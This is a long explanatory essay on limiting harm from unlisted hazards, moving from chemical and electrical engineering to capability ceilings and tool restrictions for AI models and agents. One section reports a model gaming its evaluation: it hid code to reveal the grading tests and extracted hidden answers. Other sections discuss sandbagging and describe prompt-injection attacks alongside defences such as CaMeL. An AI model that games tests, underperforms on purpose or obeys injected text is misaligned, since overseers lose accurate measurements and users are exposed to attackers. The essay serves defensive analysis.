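Designers use spark tests and the standard's tables, with a safety factor added, because comparing a capacitor's stored energy with the gas's minimum ignition energy is not enough to certify a circuit. A low-voltage spark between touching metal parts loses heat to the metal, so a capacitor that stores more than the minimum may fail to ignite the gas. But the power supply can add energy while the spark lasts. The tables group gases by how easily they ignite, and hydrogen is in the most easily ignited group.

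A designer who does not know which gas will be present can choose the limits for hydrogen's group. The design then depends less on foreseeing the hazard, but it leaves less power for the instrument. Some foresight is still needed because the limits assume ordinary air, and in air enriched with oxygen a far weaker spark can ignite the same gas. The limits also do not protect workers from being poisoned or suffocated by the gas.

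### When the safer choice moves the harm

The best-known failure of substitution involved refrigerants. Early refrigerators used ammonia, sulphur dioxide or hydrocarbons, which were toxic, flammable or both. In the 1930s manufacturers introduced chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were neither flammable nor very toxic. The change succeeded by the measures engineers had in mind. But the chemical stability that made CFCs safe in a kitchen also let them reach the upper atmosphere intact, where sunlight broke them down and released chlorine. The chlorine destroyed part of the ozone layer, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light.

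A smaller charge of CFC in each refrigerator would not have usefully limited the harm either, because the damage came from the total released by many millions of appliances. In the harm formula, *h* was tiny but *N* was enormous. *T* was about four decades, because scientists did not identify the threat until the 1970s. *A* was also large, because the gases remain in the atmosphere for decades.

Some manufacturers have since gone back to using a flammable refrigerant in very small amounts. Hendershot mentions home refrigerators that contain as little as 120 grams of isobutane. The hazard is familiar and a leak from one appliance can feed only a small fire, so limiting the quantity works as the designer intends.

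Minimising can also move harm from one place to another. Suppose a plant uses 1,200 tonnes of a flammable liquid a year, and each delivery has a 1 in 10,000 chance of spilling and exploding its entire load. The plant replaces 12 deliveries of 100 tonnes with 60 deliveries of 20 tonnes, so that it can keep a smaller stock:

| | 12 deliveries of 100 tonnes | 60 deliveries of 20 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
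| Largest spill from a delivery | 100 tonnes | 20 tonnes |
| Chance of a spill in a year | About 0.12% | About 0.6% |
| Average amount spilled per year | 0.12 tonnes | 0.12 tonnes |

The worst delivery accident is now a fifth as large, but an accident is five times as likely. The average harm may even rise, because under the cube-root rule, five 20-tonne explosions damage about 70% more ground in total than one 100-tonne explosion. But the plant also keeps less in its tanks, which makes a storage accident less severe. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on the size of that benefit and on whether the lorries pass through a town.

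Substitution can cause a similar problem. A waterworks can replace chlorine gas with bleach, but Edwards points out that this may take more truckloads. According to AIChE's *Apply Inherently Safer Design Concepts to Existing Facilities* (2023), the bleach factory may then need more chlorine, which would move some of the risk there.

### The case for moving risk knowingly

Supporters of inherently safer design have a good answer to much of this, because they never promised to remove every hazard. Kletz wrote that the method does not guarantee complete safety. Hendershot argues that a design can be inherently safer only with respect to a particular hazard, and that any change may create new ones. He tells designers to reassess the whole system with formal hazard identification methods after each change, and then to add whatever other protection it needs.

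The comparison should also cover the whole life of the plant and its supplies. Murphy and Ackroyd, in *Flixborough 50 Years On*, quote British guidance that asks designers to consider full-life costs and the associated safety risks at the concept stage. Ellis, in *Making Facilities Safer by Design*, lists increased transport of hazardous substances among the reasons for a special review. A company that makes this comparison may still accept more deliveries, but it will know that it has exchanged one risk for another. It may also find a way to avoid the exchange, such as making the material on site as needed or piping it in from a plant next door.

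This answer works for lorries and bleach, where engineers can list and estimate the harms on each side. It is much weaker for CFCs. A careful whole-life comparison in the 1930s would have covered fire, poisoning, corrosion and cost, and would probably have favoured CFCs. It would have left out ozone loss, because no one yet knew that CFCs caused it. A whole-life review looks for hazards in more places and over more years, but it can still miss some.

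### Stating the bound

A safety case that relies on a limit of this kind should therefore name the quantity, the harm and the conditions together. For the examples above, the entries would look like this:

| Limit | Quantity bounded | Known harm | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small reactor inventory | Tonnes of flammable liquid in one release | Fire and blast | Nothing else can feed the leak |
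| Class 1 electrical source | Voltage or current available to the body | Electric shock | A person touches the source and does not swallow it |
| Intrinsically safe circuit | Energy in a spark, and surface temperature | Ignition of gases in a stated group | Ordinary air, and no more faults than the standard counts |
| Small refrigerant charge | Grams of flammable gas in one appliance | Fire or explosion in the room | One appliance leaks at a time |

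In every row, somebody had to identify the kind of harm first, but not every fault that might cause it. For the substitution argument, this means that a limit at the source can reduce the expected harm from unlisted faults, provided they do damage through the material or energy that the designer has limited. Anyone proposing a limit on a model's ability would have to fill in the same four columns.

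## Setting a capability ceiling on a general-purpose model

A chemical plant can limit the tonnes of liquid in a vessel. The nearest equivalent for a general-purpose model is a limit on its capability. If a model isn't capable enough to do serious damage, it should not matter which hazards the developer failed to list, and one measurement would cover every route to severe harm.

### The argument for a ceiling

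Causing severe harm usually takes skill. Someone who wants to build a weapon or break into a well-defended network has to plan, know a great deal and recover from mistakes. A model that tried to escape its developer's control would need similar abilities. On this reasoning, a model below some level of general capability cannot cause severe harm by any route, including routes that nobody has listed.

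Let *c* be the combined ability of the model and anything users can add to it, and let *d* be the lowest ability at which at least one route leads to severe harm. The ceiling works if *c* is less than *d*.

Estimating *d* is difficult because a developer can only study routes that somebody has described. Suppose the known routes need abilities of 60, 70 and 85 on some scale, so that *d* appears to be 60. An unlisted route that needs 75 would not change *d*, but one that needs 40 would lower it to 40, and a model at 50 that had looked safe would then be above *d*. The developer therefore has to assume that no unlisted route needs much less ability than the listed ones. This assumption is weaker than the completeness claim, but it still concerns hazards that nobody has listed.

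*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes a ceiling based on the need for human control. It calls this ceiling the SAFE AI Operating Point, the level of capability and autonomy beyond which people could no longer control a system effectively. Applying the ceiling would still require finding out where that point is.

### How an inability argument differs

Developers already argue that their models lack dangerous abilities, but usually one threat at a time. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, call this an inability argument. They distinguish it from a control argument, which holds that the system could cause harm but safeguards prevent it, and from a trustworthiness argument, which holds that the system could cause harm but will not. According to Lee and colleagues, the typical inability claim is that the model cannot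 perform some named harmful task.

Barrett and colleagues examine an existing template whose top claim is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Two claims support it. The first is that, even without safeguards, the model would not help attackers who use conventional methods. Testers can investigate this by giving the model tasks taken from known attacks. The second is that the model poses no risk of novel attacks, which is a completeness claim for a single category of harm.

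They also calculated how confident a developer would have to be in each part of such an argument. For a fragment with seven parts, 95% confidence in the whole required about 99.3% confidence in each part, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. The calculation assumes that every part must hold and that the parts are independent. A case covering many threats would have many more parts, which makes a single general measurement appealing to developers.

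Company frameworks mostly follow the threat-by-threat approach. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To qualify for tracking, a risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing risks, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. A hazard nobody has thought of cannot be measured, so it cannot qualify. The version of Anthropic's framework graded in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* likewise set separate thresholds for weapons and for automated AI research, and scored 25% on whether its thresholds were quantitative for all risks.

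### Four ways to set the ceiling

**Training compute** is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 operations (AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*). The developer can contest this by showing that the model's actual capabilities pose no such risk (Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The European Commission can also designate other models as posing systemic risk, and can base that decision on a model's autonomy or use of tools (AI Act Service Desk).

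California's threshold is 10^26 training operations, including any later training by the developer. *California SB 53* (2025), as recorded in AGORA, requires the largest developers above that threshold to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will cause mass casualties or very large financial losses by giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, committing cyberattacks or serious crimes unsupervised, or evading control. The definition therefore excludes unforeseeable hazards.

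Developers may exceed either threshold if they accept the extra duties, so neither is a ceiling. A government or company could make either one a ceiling by refusing to go above it. Compute has practical advantages here. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that officials can count it, detect it and restrict access to it, and that few companies make the chips. But the preamble to the EU law, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reprints, calls for thresholds that strongly predict capability and risk. In April 2026, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* reported that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

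**A combined benchmark index** measures ability more directly. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a Capabilities Index that puts results from many tests on one scale. It estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability together, so it can compare models that took different tests. A developer could set a maximum score without listing any threats. However, the index provides little information about skills that the tests leave out, and existing tests concentrate on subjects such as mathematics, programming and science.

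**Task length** is the measure used by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The tasks mostly involve software. METR has used the results in safety judgements about particular threats. In 2025, it estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and judged the model a low-risk improvement in terms of automated AI research and rogue replication (a model copying itself and running outside anyone's control).

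**Removal of selected knowledge**, through the data filtering and unlearning described earlier, lowers ability only in subjects that somebody has already judged dangerous.

| Ceiling | What it measures | Does it need a hazard list? |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Size of the training run | No |
| Combined benchmark index | Performance on existing tests | No, but the tests must cover the abilities that matter |
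| Task length | Longest software tasks the model can usually finish | Not to measure it, but yes to say which length is dangerous for a given threat |
| Removal of selected knowledge | Ability in chosen subjects | Yes |

### Ability added after training

A ceiling on training compute applies when training ends, but people can make the model more capable afterwards. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes two ways of doing this without further training. Users can spend more compute when the model runs (at inference), by letting it reason for longer or by taking many attempts and keeping the best. They can also build it into an agent with tools and a memory. In the paper's illustration, an ability that would normally need 10^26 operations of training needs only 10^24, because extra compute at inference makes up the difference. Such a model's training compute would be a tenth of the EU's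 threshold and a hundredth of California's.

Fine-tuning, or training a finished model on additional examples, also typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). California counts a developer's own fine-tuning toward its compute threshold, but a customer who fine-tunes a model below the threshold does not put the original developer above it. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that distillation can't directly produce a model better than the best existing one, but it spreads advanced abilities quickly, even from models that developers keep private.

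Even without these additions, a fixed compute ceiling allows more ability each year as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, then after three years a model trained with 10^25 operations would match one that needed 8 × 10^25 at the start. *The Closing Window* (2026) therefore treats thresholds as effective only if models trainable below them remain non-dangerous.

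A developer can meet part of this objection by testing the model with good tools, generous inference compute and fine-tuning, then applying the ceiling to the result. A company that runs the model on its own computers can also limit what customers add to it. It loses that control once it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, because anyone can then modify a copy. Tests also cannot cover tools that nobody has invented yet, so a claim that the model stays below the ceiling needs an expiry date.

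### Narrow models with dangerous abilities

In 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, reported that their drug-discovery software could also generate designs for thousands of highly toxic molecules within hours. They made none of the molecules. The software could not hold a conversation or plan a project, and it would have scored close to zero on a test of general ability.

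The study shows that software with almost no general ability can still have one ability relevant to severe harm. It does not show that the software alone could have caused mass harm, because making and using a poison takes much more than a proposed molecule, but a person with the other skills could supply the rest.

A ceiling for general-purpose models can reasonably exclude specialist software, provided the developer states this in the safety case and somebody else deals with that software. General-purpose models can also be uneven. A model that scores 20% on 19 tests and 95% on a twentieth has an average of about 24%, almost the same as a model that scores 24% on all of them. Epoch's method is more sophisticated than a plain average, but any single number leaves out some of this variation. A developer could set a separate limit on each test score, which would catch the uneven model if one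 of the tests happened to measure the dangerous skill.

### Harms that take little ability

Some harms depend more on people's trust than on a model's skill. ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, mostly turned users' statements into questions. Weizenbaum was disturbed by how quickly some users confided in it. A modern chatbot can flatter a user who is making a bad decision, or encourage someone to rely on it instead of seeing a doctor, even if it can't perform difficult tasks.

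Lowering a ceiling could reduce these harms if people trusted a weaker model less, but it could also increase them, because people who still trusted it would get more wrong answers. As with CFCs, *h* may be small while *N* is very large. If 10 million people use a chatbot each day and one in a million follows a dangerously wrong answer, 10 people a day are at risk.

OpenAI leaves most harms of this kind to policies outside its framework. Persuasion is one example, and the framework's requirement that a risk be instantaneous or irremediable tends to exclude harms that build up slowly. This may be a sensible way to divide the work, but developers cannot claim that a safety case based on a capability ceiling also covers these harms.

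### Many weak copies

A capability ceiling limits what each copy of a model can do, but a user may run thousands of copies. Suppose a weak model has a 1 in 1,000 chance per attempt of finding a way into a particular computer system, and the attacker would know which attempt had worked. A thousand independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of at least one success, and 5,000 would have more than a 99% chance.

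Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so their attempts are not independent. If a model lacks an idea that the task requires, adding copies may never supply it. A 50% time horizon does not show whether failures are random, since a model could pass half the tasks every time and fail the other half every time. But copies can divide a long job among themselves if it splits neatly into short ones. A developer who relies on a ceiling should therefore test groups of copies as well as single ones, and limit how many can work together.

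### How METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol

Enforcing a capability ceiling requires measuring how capable a model is. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest flagship, and found that the result depended on how METR treated the model's cheating. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic agent set-up. In some tasks, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to mark its work. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

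METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range in which METR trusts its tests |

If a developer had set a ceiling of 24 hours, the model would have passed under the standard method and failed under the other two. Even the pass would have been doubtful, because the interval extends to 40 hours. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

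Neither counting cheating on a test as failure nor counting it as success gives a reliable upper limit on a model's capability. Counting it as failure makes sense for measuring how much useful work a model can do, but a ceiling concerns the most it can do, and finding a flaw in a test takes skill that could also help an agent get round a security control. Counting every cheat as a success probably exaggerates the model's capability, because finding a leaked answer can be much easier than solving the problem.

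METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend, which suggested that the model was not far beyond its competitors. OpenAI's staff had to approve the post before publication, but METR reports that their review did not change its conclusions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which followed in July, placed the model below the company's High threshold for self-improvement but treated it as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry.

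### Hidden ability and the pace of improvement

Passing a test shows that a model can do something, but a model that fails may still be able to do it. The testers may have given it poor instructions or too few tools, or it may have underperformed deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. METR noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about the test environment and seemed well aware of its situation. METR did not report sandbagging, and a model that cheats to pass a task is presumably not trying to score low on it. Still, a model that can recognise a test could behave differently when the result affects whether its developer releases it.

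New models also use up a safety margin quickly. METR's estimates rose from 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025, to 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol about seven months later, even with cheating counted as failure. They increased about fourfold, doubling every three to four months. The comparison is rough because METR changed its set of tasks between the two estimates and both have wide intervals. At that rate, though, a developer that kept its best model at half the dangerous level would reach that level in less than four months unless it held later models back.

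A developer's models may also outgrow its tests before reaching the capability ceiling. Testing whether a model can do a month's work, for example, requires a supply of month-long tasks and enough people to time on them.

### The case for a low ceiling

Defenders of capability ceilings can accept most of these objections and still argue for a ceiling set far below any known danger. The most severe routes tend to be long, and a model that often makes mistakes seldom completes a long sequence of steps. Suppose a task has 100 steps, each must succeed, and the model cannot go back to correct an error:

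- With a 95% chance of success at each step, the model completes the task about 0.6% of the time.
- With an 80% chance at each step, it completes the task about once in 5 billion attempts.

A capability ceiling does not depend on knowing the steps of an attack, so it applies to unlisted routes as well as listed ones. A weak model probably will not plan and carry out an elaborate attack alone, because many steps must succeed, though retries, error correction and human help all raise the chances. A ceiling offers much less protection against short routes, because a model with an 80% chance of success per step completes a five-step task about a third of the time.

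A margin protects against some errors in measuring *c* and estimating *d*. If the easiest known route needs an ability of 60, a ceiling of 30 is still low enough when the easiest unlisted route needs only 40. Choosing the size of the margin is difficult because there is little experience of how much less ability an unlisted route might need than the known ones.

Leaving this margin also means giving up much useful ability. OpenAI assesses GPT-5.6 Sol as already at a High level in two dangerous areas, so a ceiling well below known danger would rule it out. Developers of the most capable models therefore can't use this argument for their main products and have to argue that other safeguards make a capable model safe enough. A company that can do its work with a much smaller model has a better chance of making the ceiling argument.

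Even a low ceiling does not determine who may use the abilities beneath it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* recommends pairing the ceiling with access rules that become stricter as capability rises, because some abilities are dangerous only when certain people have them. Ansari would keep compute thresholds as a first screen for models that need closer examination. Both uses of a ceiling are more realistic than treating it as proof that everything below it is safe.

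### The coding agent under a ceiling

Suppose the company with the coding agent switches to a weaker model. With all its tools and plenty of inference compute, the new model has a 50% time horizon of one hour. The safety case could record the limit in the same four columns as a limit on material or energy:

| Limit | Quantity bounded | Known harm | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour capability ceiling | Length of software task the model completes half the time | Long, skilled attacks | Tests reveal the model's full ability, nobody adds to it later, and copies do not work together |

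The quantity in the second column is a test result, and nobody has a rule for converting hours of software work into harm.

The agent's unidentified fault may require no skill to cause harm. In that case *N*, *q* and *T* do not change, and the agent still harms 730 sessions a year. If the weaker model triggers the fault twice as often, the total rises to 1,460. The company can reasonably expect a lower worst case for harms that take many skilled steps, but it cannot claim to have reduced the expected number of harmed sessions.

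## Restricting an AI agent's tools and permissions

An agent may not need any skill to cause harm through a fault, but it usually needs access. Even a highly capable agent cannot delete a customer database it cannot reach. Least privilege is the long-standing computer security rule of giving each person or program only the access its task requires. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list it first among ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents.

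### How limited access caps the harm

Suppose a customer has 40 software projects, and an agent uses one credential (a password, key or token that a system accepts as proof of permission) for all of them. One session that goes wrong could damage all 40 projects. If each session instead gets a credential for one project, it can damage at most one. This makes the largest possible *h* 40 times smaller without anyone having to predict what would go wrong. A credential that expires after an hour also limits *A*, because a thief who copies it has at most an hour to use it.

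This limit applies to each session separately. *N* stays the same, so a fault that appears in 40 sessions on 40 projects can still damage every project.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends identifying the most serious result an agent can produce without a decision from anyone else. One of its examples is an agent that reads customer records and drafts replies. Requiring a person to approve each reply limits what the agent can send, but the agent has already read the records, and the information could still leave by another permitted path.

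### Enforced limits and instructions

A developer who wants to keep an agent away from a live database can withhold the credential or write "never touch the live database" in the agent's instructions. A reviewer can tell these restrictions apart by asking whether the agent could connect if it tried. An agent with the credential could connect despite the instruction, while an agent without it could not.

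Instructions can fail because the model misreads them or an attacker's text overrides them. They can also disappear during a long task, when the agent's software compresses earlier material to save space. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned about this in interim advice published on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems did things nobody had authorised. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports that the NCSC suggested repeating critical instructions but told organisations not to rely on prompting alone.

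An instruction also can't help if the user doesn't think to give it, as a case from the same month shows. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government security agency, described news reports of an AI assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the change. A booking system that let customers change only their own bookings would have blocked the removal, whatever led the assistant to attempt it.

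Instructions are still useful for things that software cannot easily check, such as keeping a change simple or asking when a request is unclear. But a safety case should not count them as a limit on what the agent can do, because they work only if the model follows them. An enforced limit does not need the model's cooperation, though it is only as strong as the software behind it.

### How CaMeL works without recognising an attack

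An ordinary agent has difficulty resisting prompt injection because the user's request and the attacker's hidden instructions both reach the model as text. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere proposed CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), a design that keeps the two apart. It builds on programmer Simon Willison's earlier proposal to use two models, one that plans and one that reads.

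Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's email address in a team's chat channel and tell him that the meeting is at 3 p.m. Following the description by Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, CaMeL would handle the request like this:

1. A "privileged" model sees the user's request but none of the chat messages. It writes a short program that reads the channel, extracts the address and sends the message.
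2. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, runs the program and fetches the messages.
3. A "quarantined" model reads the messages and returns an email address. It has no tools.
4. The interpreter stores the address with a label that records where it came from and who may see it.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the action and the labels against a policy, which is a rule written in code. It then allows or refuses the action.

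Suppose an attacker has posted a message in the channel telling the agent to forward the company's files. The quarantined model may follow the instruction, but it cannot forward anything. The privileged model never reads the message, so the program does not change. The attacker can still make the quarantined model return a false address, but if the policy forbids sending messages to addresses taken from the channel, the interpreter will not send anything to that address. No part of the system has to identify the attacker's message as an attack.

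That policy would also refuse Bob's real address. A more permissive policy would let the agent complete the task, but could also let it send the meeting time to the attacker. CaMeL's protection therefore depends on someone choosing suitable policies.

### What the protection costs and leaves out

Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, report that an agent using CaMeL completed 67% of tasks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks such as handling email and making bank payments. Debenedetti and colleagues, in the revised version of the original CaMeL paper, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), report 77% with CaMeL and 84% without protection, a drop of about one-twelfth in the tasks completed. These figures measure how much useful work the agent can still do, not how much harm CaMeL prevents.

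Tallam and Miller attribute many of the failures to treating all untrusted data as equally risky. They suggest lighter checks for actions that only read public data, and full checks for irreversible actions such as sending money. This would probably let the agent complete more tasks, but someone would have to sort the actions correctly.

CaMeL also has gaps. It trusts the user's own request, which may contain text copied from an attacker. Information can leak indirectly, for example if the number of times a program contacts a website depends on a secret and somebody counts the visits. The privileged model can also make mistakes. If it writes a program that deletes the wrong folder, the interpreter will run it unless a policy forbids the deletion.

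Each policy also applies to one action at a time, which makes some rules hard to express. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that requires every incident ticket to be resolved or escalated before the agent finishes. Their extension, CaMeLoT, converts the program into a map of its possible steps and checks the whole map before the agent uses any tool. It simplifies loops to keep the map finite, so it may reject some safe programs. The security team still has to write the rule or describe it in words that the system can translate.

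### The design patterns and the Rule of Two

CaMeL is one of several ways to limit what an attacker's text can do. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six patterns based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so their patterns restrict agents to narrower work.

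Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent have no more than two of three abilities in one session, unless a person supervises it or the developer has another reliable check. The three abilities are reading untrustworthy material, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating externally.

| Design | Restriction | What an attacker's text can still do |
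|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading untrusted text | Change the content of an action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document wrongly classified |
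| CaMeL | Software tracks where each value came from and checks every action | Change values in ways the policies allow |
| Rule of Two | The agent lacks one of the three properties, or somebody supervises it | Depends on which property is missing |

Stricter designs require developers to foresee less, but they also limit what the agent can do. For a coding agent, the safest option Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider is to have a quarantined model convert outside documentation into a rigid technical description, for example, one that limits function names to 30 characters. The conversion would probably remove any hidden instructions, but it would also remove the explanations and examples that programmers rely on.

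All these designs address attacks through text, but an agent can also fail without an attacker. In Meta's example, an internal coding agent can access and change sensitive systems, so its developers filter what it reads by author. The agent satisfies the rule, but it could still damage those systems by mistake. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not sufficiently protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and describes it as a supplement to least privilege.

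### Harmless permissions that combine

Anyone applying least privilege has to decide which permissions are safe to grant. Even permission to read web pages can expose private data, because an agent that can construct its own web addresses can put the data in one and send it to whoever runs the site. The travel assistant in Meta's example therefore visits only addresses from trusted sources.

Permissions that are acceptable separately can also be harmful together. OpenAI describes an invoice-processing agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to expire. The supplier is approved and the price is within the limit, so the agent could pay to renew the subscription. But renewing it would commit the company to a contract that nobody authorised. OpenAI also warns that an agent with access to sensitive data could leak it if the agent can also send messages outside the company.

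Testing every combination of tools soon becomes impractical. An agent with 20 tools has 190 possible pairs, which a reviewer could examine, but more than a million possible groups of two or more, even without counting the different orders in which the agent could use them. An update can also add a new action to a tool that the reviewer has already approved.

The same arithmetic is a strong argument for least privilege. With 10 tools instead of 20, there are only 45 pairs and about 1,000 groups. Removing a tool eliminates every combination that needs it, including harmful ones nobody had thought of. The count can mislead, though, because some tools are much broader than others. With a command line alone, an agent can run almost any program.

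Even experts cannot always show that what an agent does is low-risk. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, has called for research on how to prove that an action is low-risk, according to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*. He asked, for example, whether AI could examine a program and determine every network connection it could ever make. He was discussing automated cyber defence, but anyone who approves a tool for an agent faces a similar problem.

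### An agent that can only produce text

An agent with no tools can still cause harm through the text it writes. Tallam and Miller describe a document containing a line that tells the reader to forward the file to an outside address. Even if the agent has no permission to send files, it may repeat the line when it summarises the document, and an employee who does have permission may follow it.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a similar attack on a coding agent that is not allowed to download software. An attacker can get the agent to write code that refers to a malicious package. When the code fails to run because the package is missing, the programmer may install it.

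A model can also mislead people without an attacker, for example by giving a confident but wrong explanation. Requiring human approval helps if the person checks carefully, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. Limits on tools therefore do not cap the harm from text, which depends on what readers believe and what they can do.

### The NCSC's advice on permissions

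In its August advice, the NCSC counts every credential available to an agent as part of its potential "blast radius", meaning the damage possible if the agent malfunctions or an attacker takes control. Turner reports that this includes sessions in which somebody has already logged in. The NCSC recommends that each agent have its own identity, separate from any human user's, and only the permissions its task requires. Credentials should expire as soon as is practical. A separate program can add a credential to the agent's requests as they pass through, so the agent never holds it. Where possible, the network should block all connections except those on an approved list.

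An organisation can follow these recommendations without knowing what fault an agent might have. But according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC also says that before deploying an agent, organisations should examine how its prompts, tools and networks could lead to harm, and use the results to choose further controls. The advice supports the weak version of the substitution argument, in which organisations set general limits and also look for specific hazards.

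### The coding agent with fewer permissions

Suppose the coding agent has credentials for customers' production systems, the live systems their users depend on, and can publish code directly. The company then withdraws both permissions. The agent can still edit a project and run tests, but it can only propose changes as drafts for a person to accept or reject. OpenAI describes a similar arrangement for an agent that fixes a bug, and notes that the agent may still waste time or propose something harmful.

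| Harm | Effect of withdrawing the permissions |
|---|---|
| The agent deletes or alters live data directly | Capped at zero, if it has no other route |
| The agent publishes faulty code without review | Capped at zero, on the same condition |
| The agent damages files in the project it is editing | Unchanged |
| The agent leaks the project's code | Unchanged while it can reach the internet |
| The agent writes faulty code and a person accepts it | Less likely if the reviewer notices the fault, but no smaller if the reviewer misses it |
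| The agent misleads the user | Unchanged |

The effect on the 730 harmed sessions a year depends on how the unidentified fault causes harm. If a tenth of those sessions caused harm only through the withdrawn permissions, the total would fall by 73, to 657, and if none did, it would stay at 730. The company cannot know how far the total will fall, but it can claim that a single session can no longer directly destroy a customer's live data. Withdrawing the permissions therefore lowers the maximum *h*, a benefit that the count of harmed sessions does not capture.

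That claim holds only if the agent cannot recover the permissions indirectly. Many software teams use a build system that automatically runs the code in each draft to test it. If the build system also holds the key for publishing, code written by the agent could use that key during a test, before anyone has reviewed the draft. The company also has to keep the key away from those tests, and it can do so only after somebody notices the connection.

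## Containing biological agents of unknown hazard

Withdrawing permissions from an AI agent blocks only the routes to harm that somebody has noticed. Microbiologists have the same difficulty with an organism they have not identified, because they do not know how it spreads or what it does to people. They respond by enclosing it and opening the enclosure only as they learn more. In the harm formula, this limits *h* and *A* outside the barrier. (In this section, an agent is a microbe, virus or other biological material that can cause disease.)

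### The four biosafety levels

The main American guide is *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, published by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). It is advisory, and it sorts laboratory precautions into four biosafety levels (BSL), each adding to the one below. The table draws on the *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2021) by ABSA International, an association of biosafety professionals.

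| Level | Agents | Some of the precautions |
|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Well-characterised agents not known to consistently cause disease in healthy adults | Gloves, hand-washing, decontaminated surfaces |
| BSL-2 | Agents linked to human disease, with moderate risk | Limited access, and a ventilated safety cabinet for work that may splash or create a mist |
| BSL-3 | Agents that may cause serious or lethal disease when inhaled | All open work in a cabinet, two self-closing doors, air that flows into the laboratory |
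| BSL-4 | Agents that often kill, spread through the air and have no vaccine or treatment, and related agents whose risk of transmission is unknown | A sealed room with airlocks, suits with their own air supply, a shower on the way out |

An unknown agent cannot qualify for BSL-1, because that level is only for well-characterised agents. NIH applies the same logic to its risk groups, which rank the agents themselves. According to guidance from Florida State University, an agent missing from the lists for the three higher groups does not automatically belong in the lowest, and somebody has to assess it first. In an ordinary hazard log, by contrast, a hazard that nobody has entered gets no precautions.

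### Starting high and coming down

An edition of the BMBL that CDC has since replaced recommended BSL-3 for all unknown samples, and BSL-4 if there was evidence that the agent spread through the air. An expert committee also assigned BSL-3 to every registered insect- or tick-borne virus that laboratories had too little experience with, and then re-evaluated the classification.

The current definition of BSL-4 keeps part of this idea by including little-known relatives of the most dangerous agents. According to Florida State University's *BSL-4*, work with a close relative may move to a lower level once there are enough data.

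Starting with high containment has drawbacks. CDC's *Biological Risk Assessment*, a chapter from the previous edition, advises laboratories to consider extra safeguards while information is lacking. But it also warns that unnecessary precautions are a burden, and that staff may respond by bypassing the ones they need.

The rule also works only if somebody realises that the material is uncharacterised. The same chapter mentions several laboratory workers who caught lymphocytic choriomeningitis virus, which can infect the brain and its lining, after handling mice that carried a line of tumour cells. Nobody knew that the cells carried the virus, so the workers had no reason to apply a rule for unknown agents.

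### How much the risk assessment may decide

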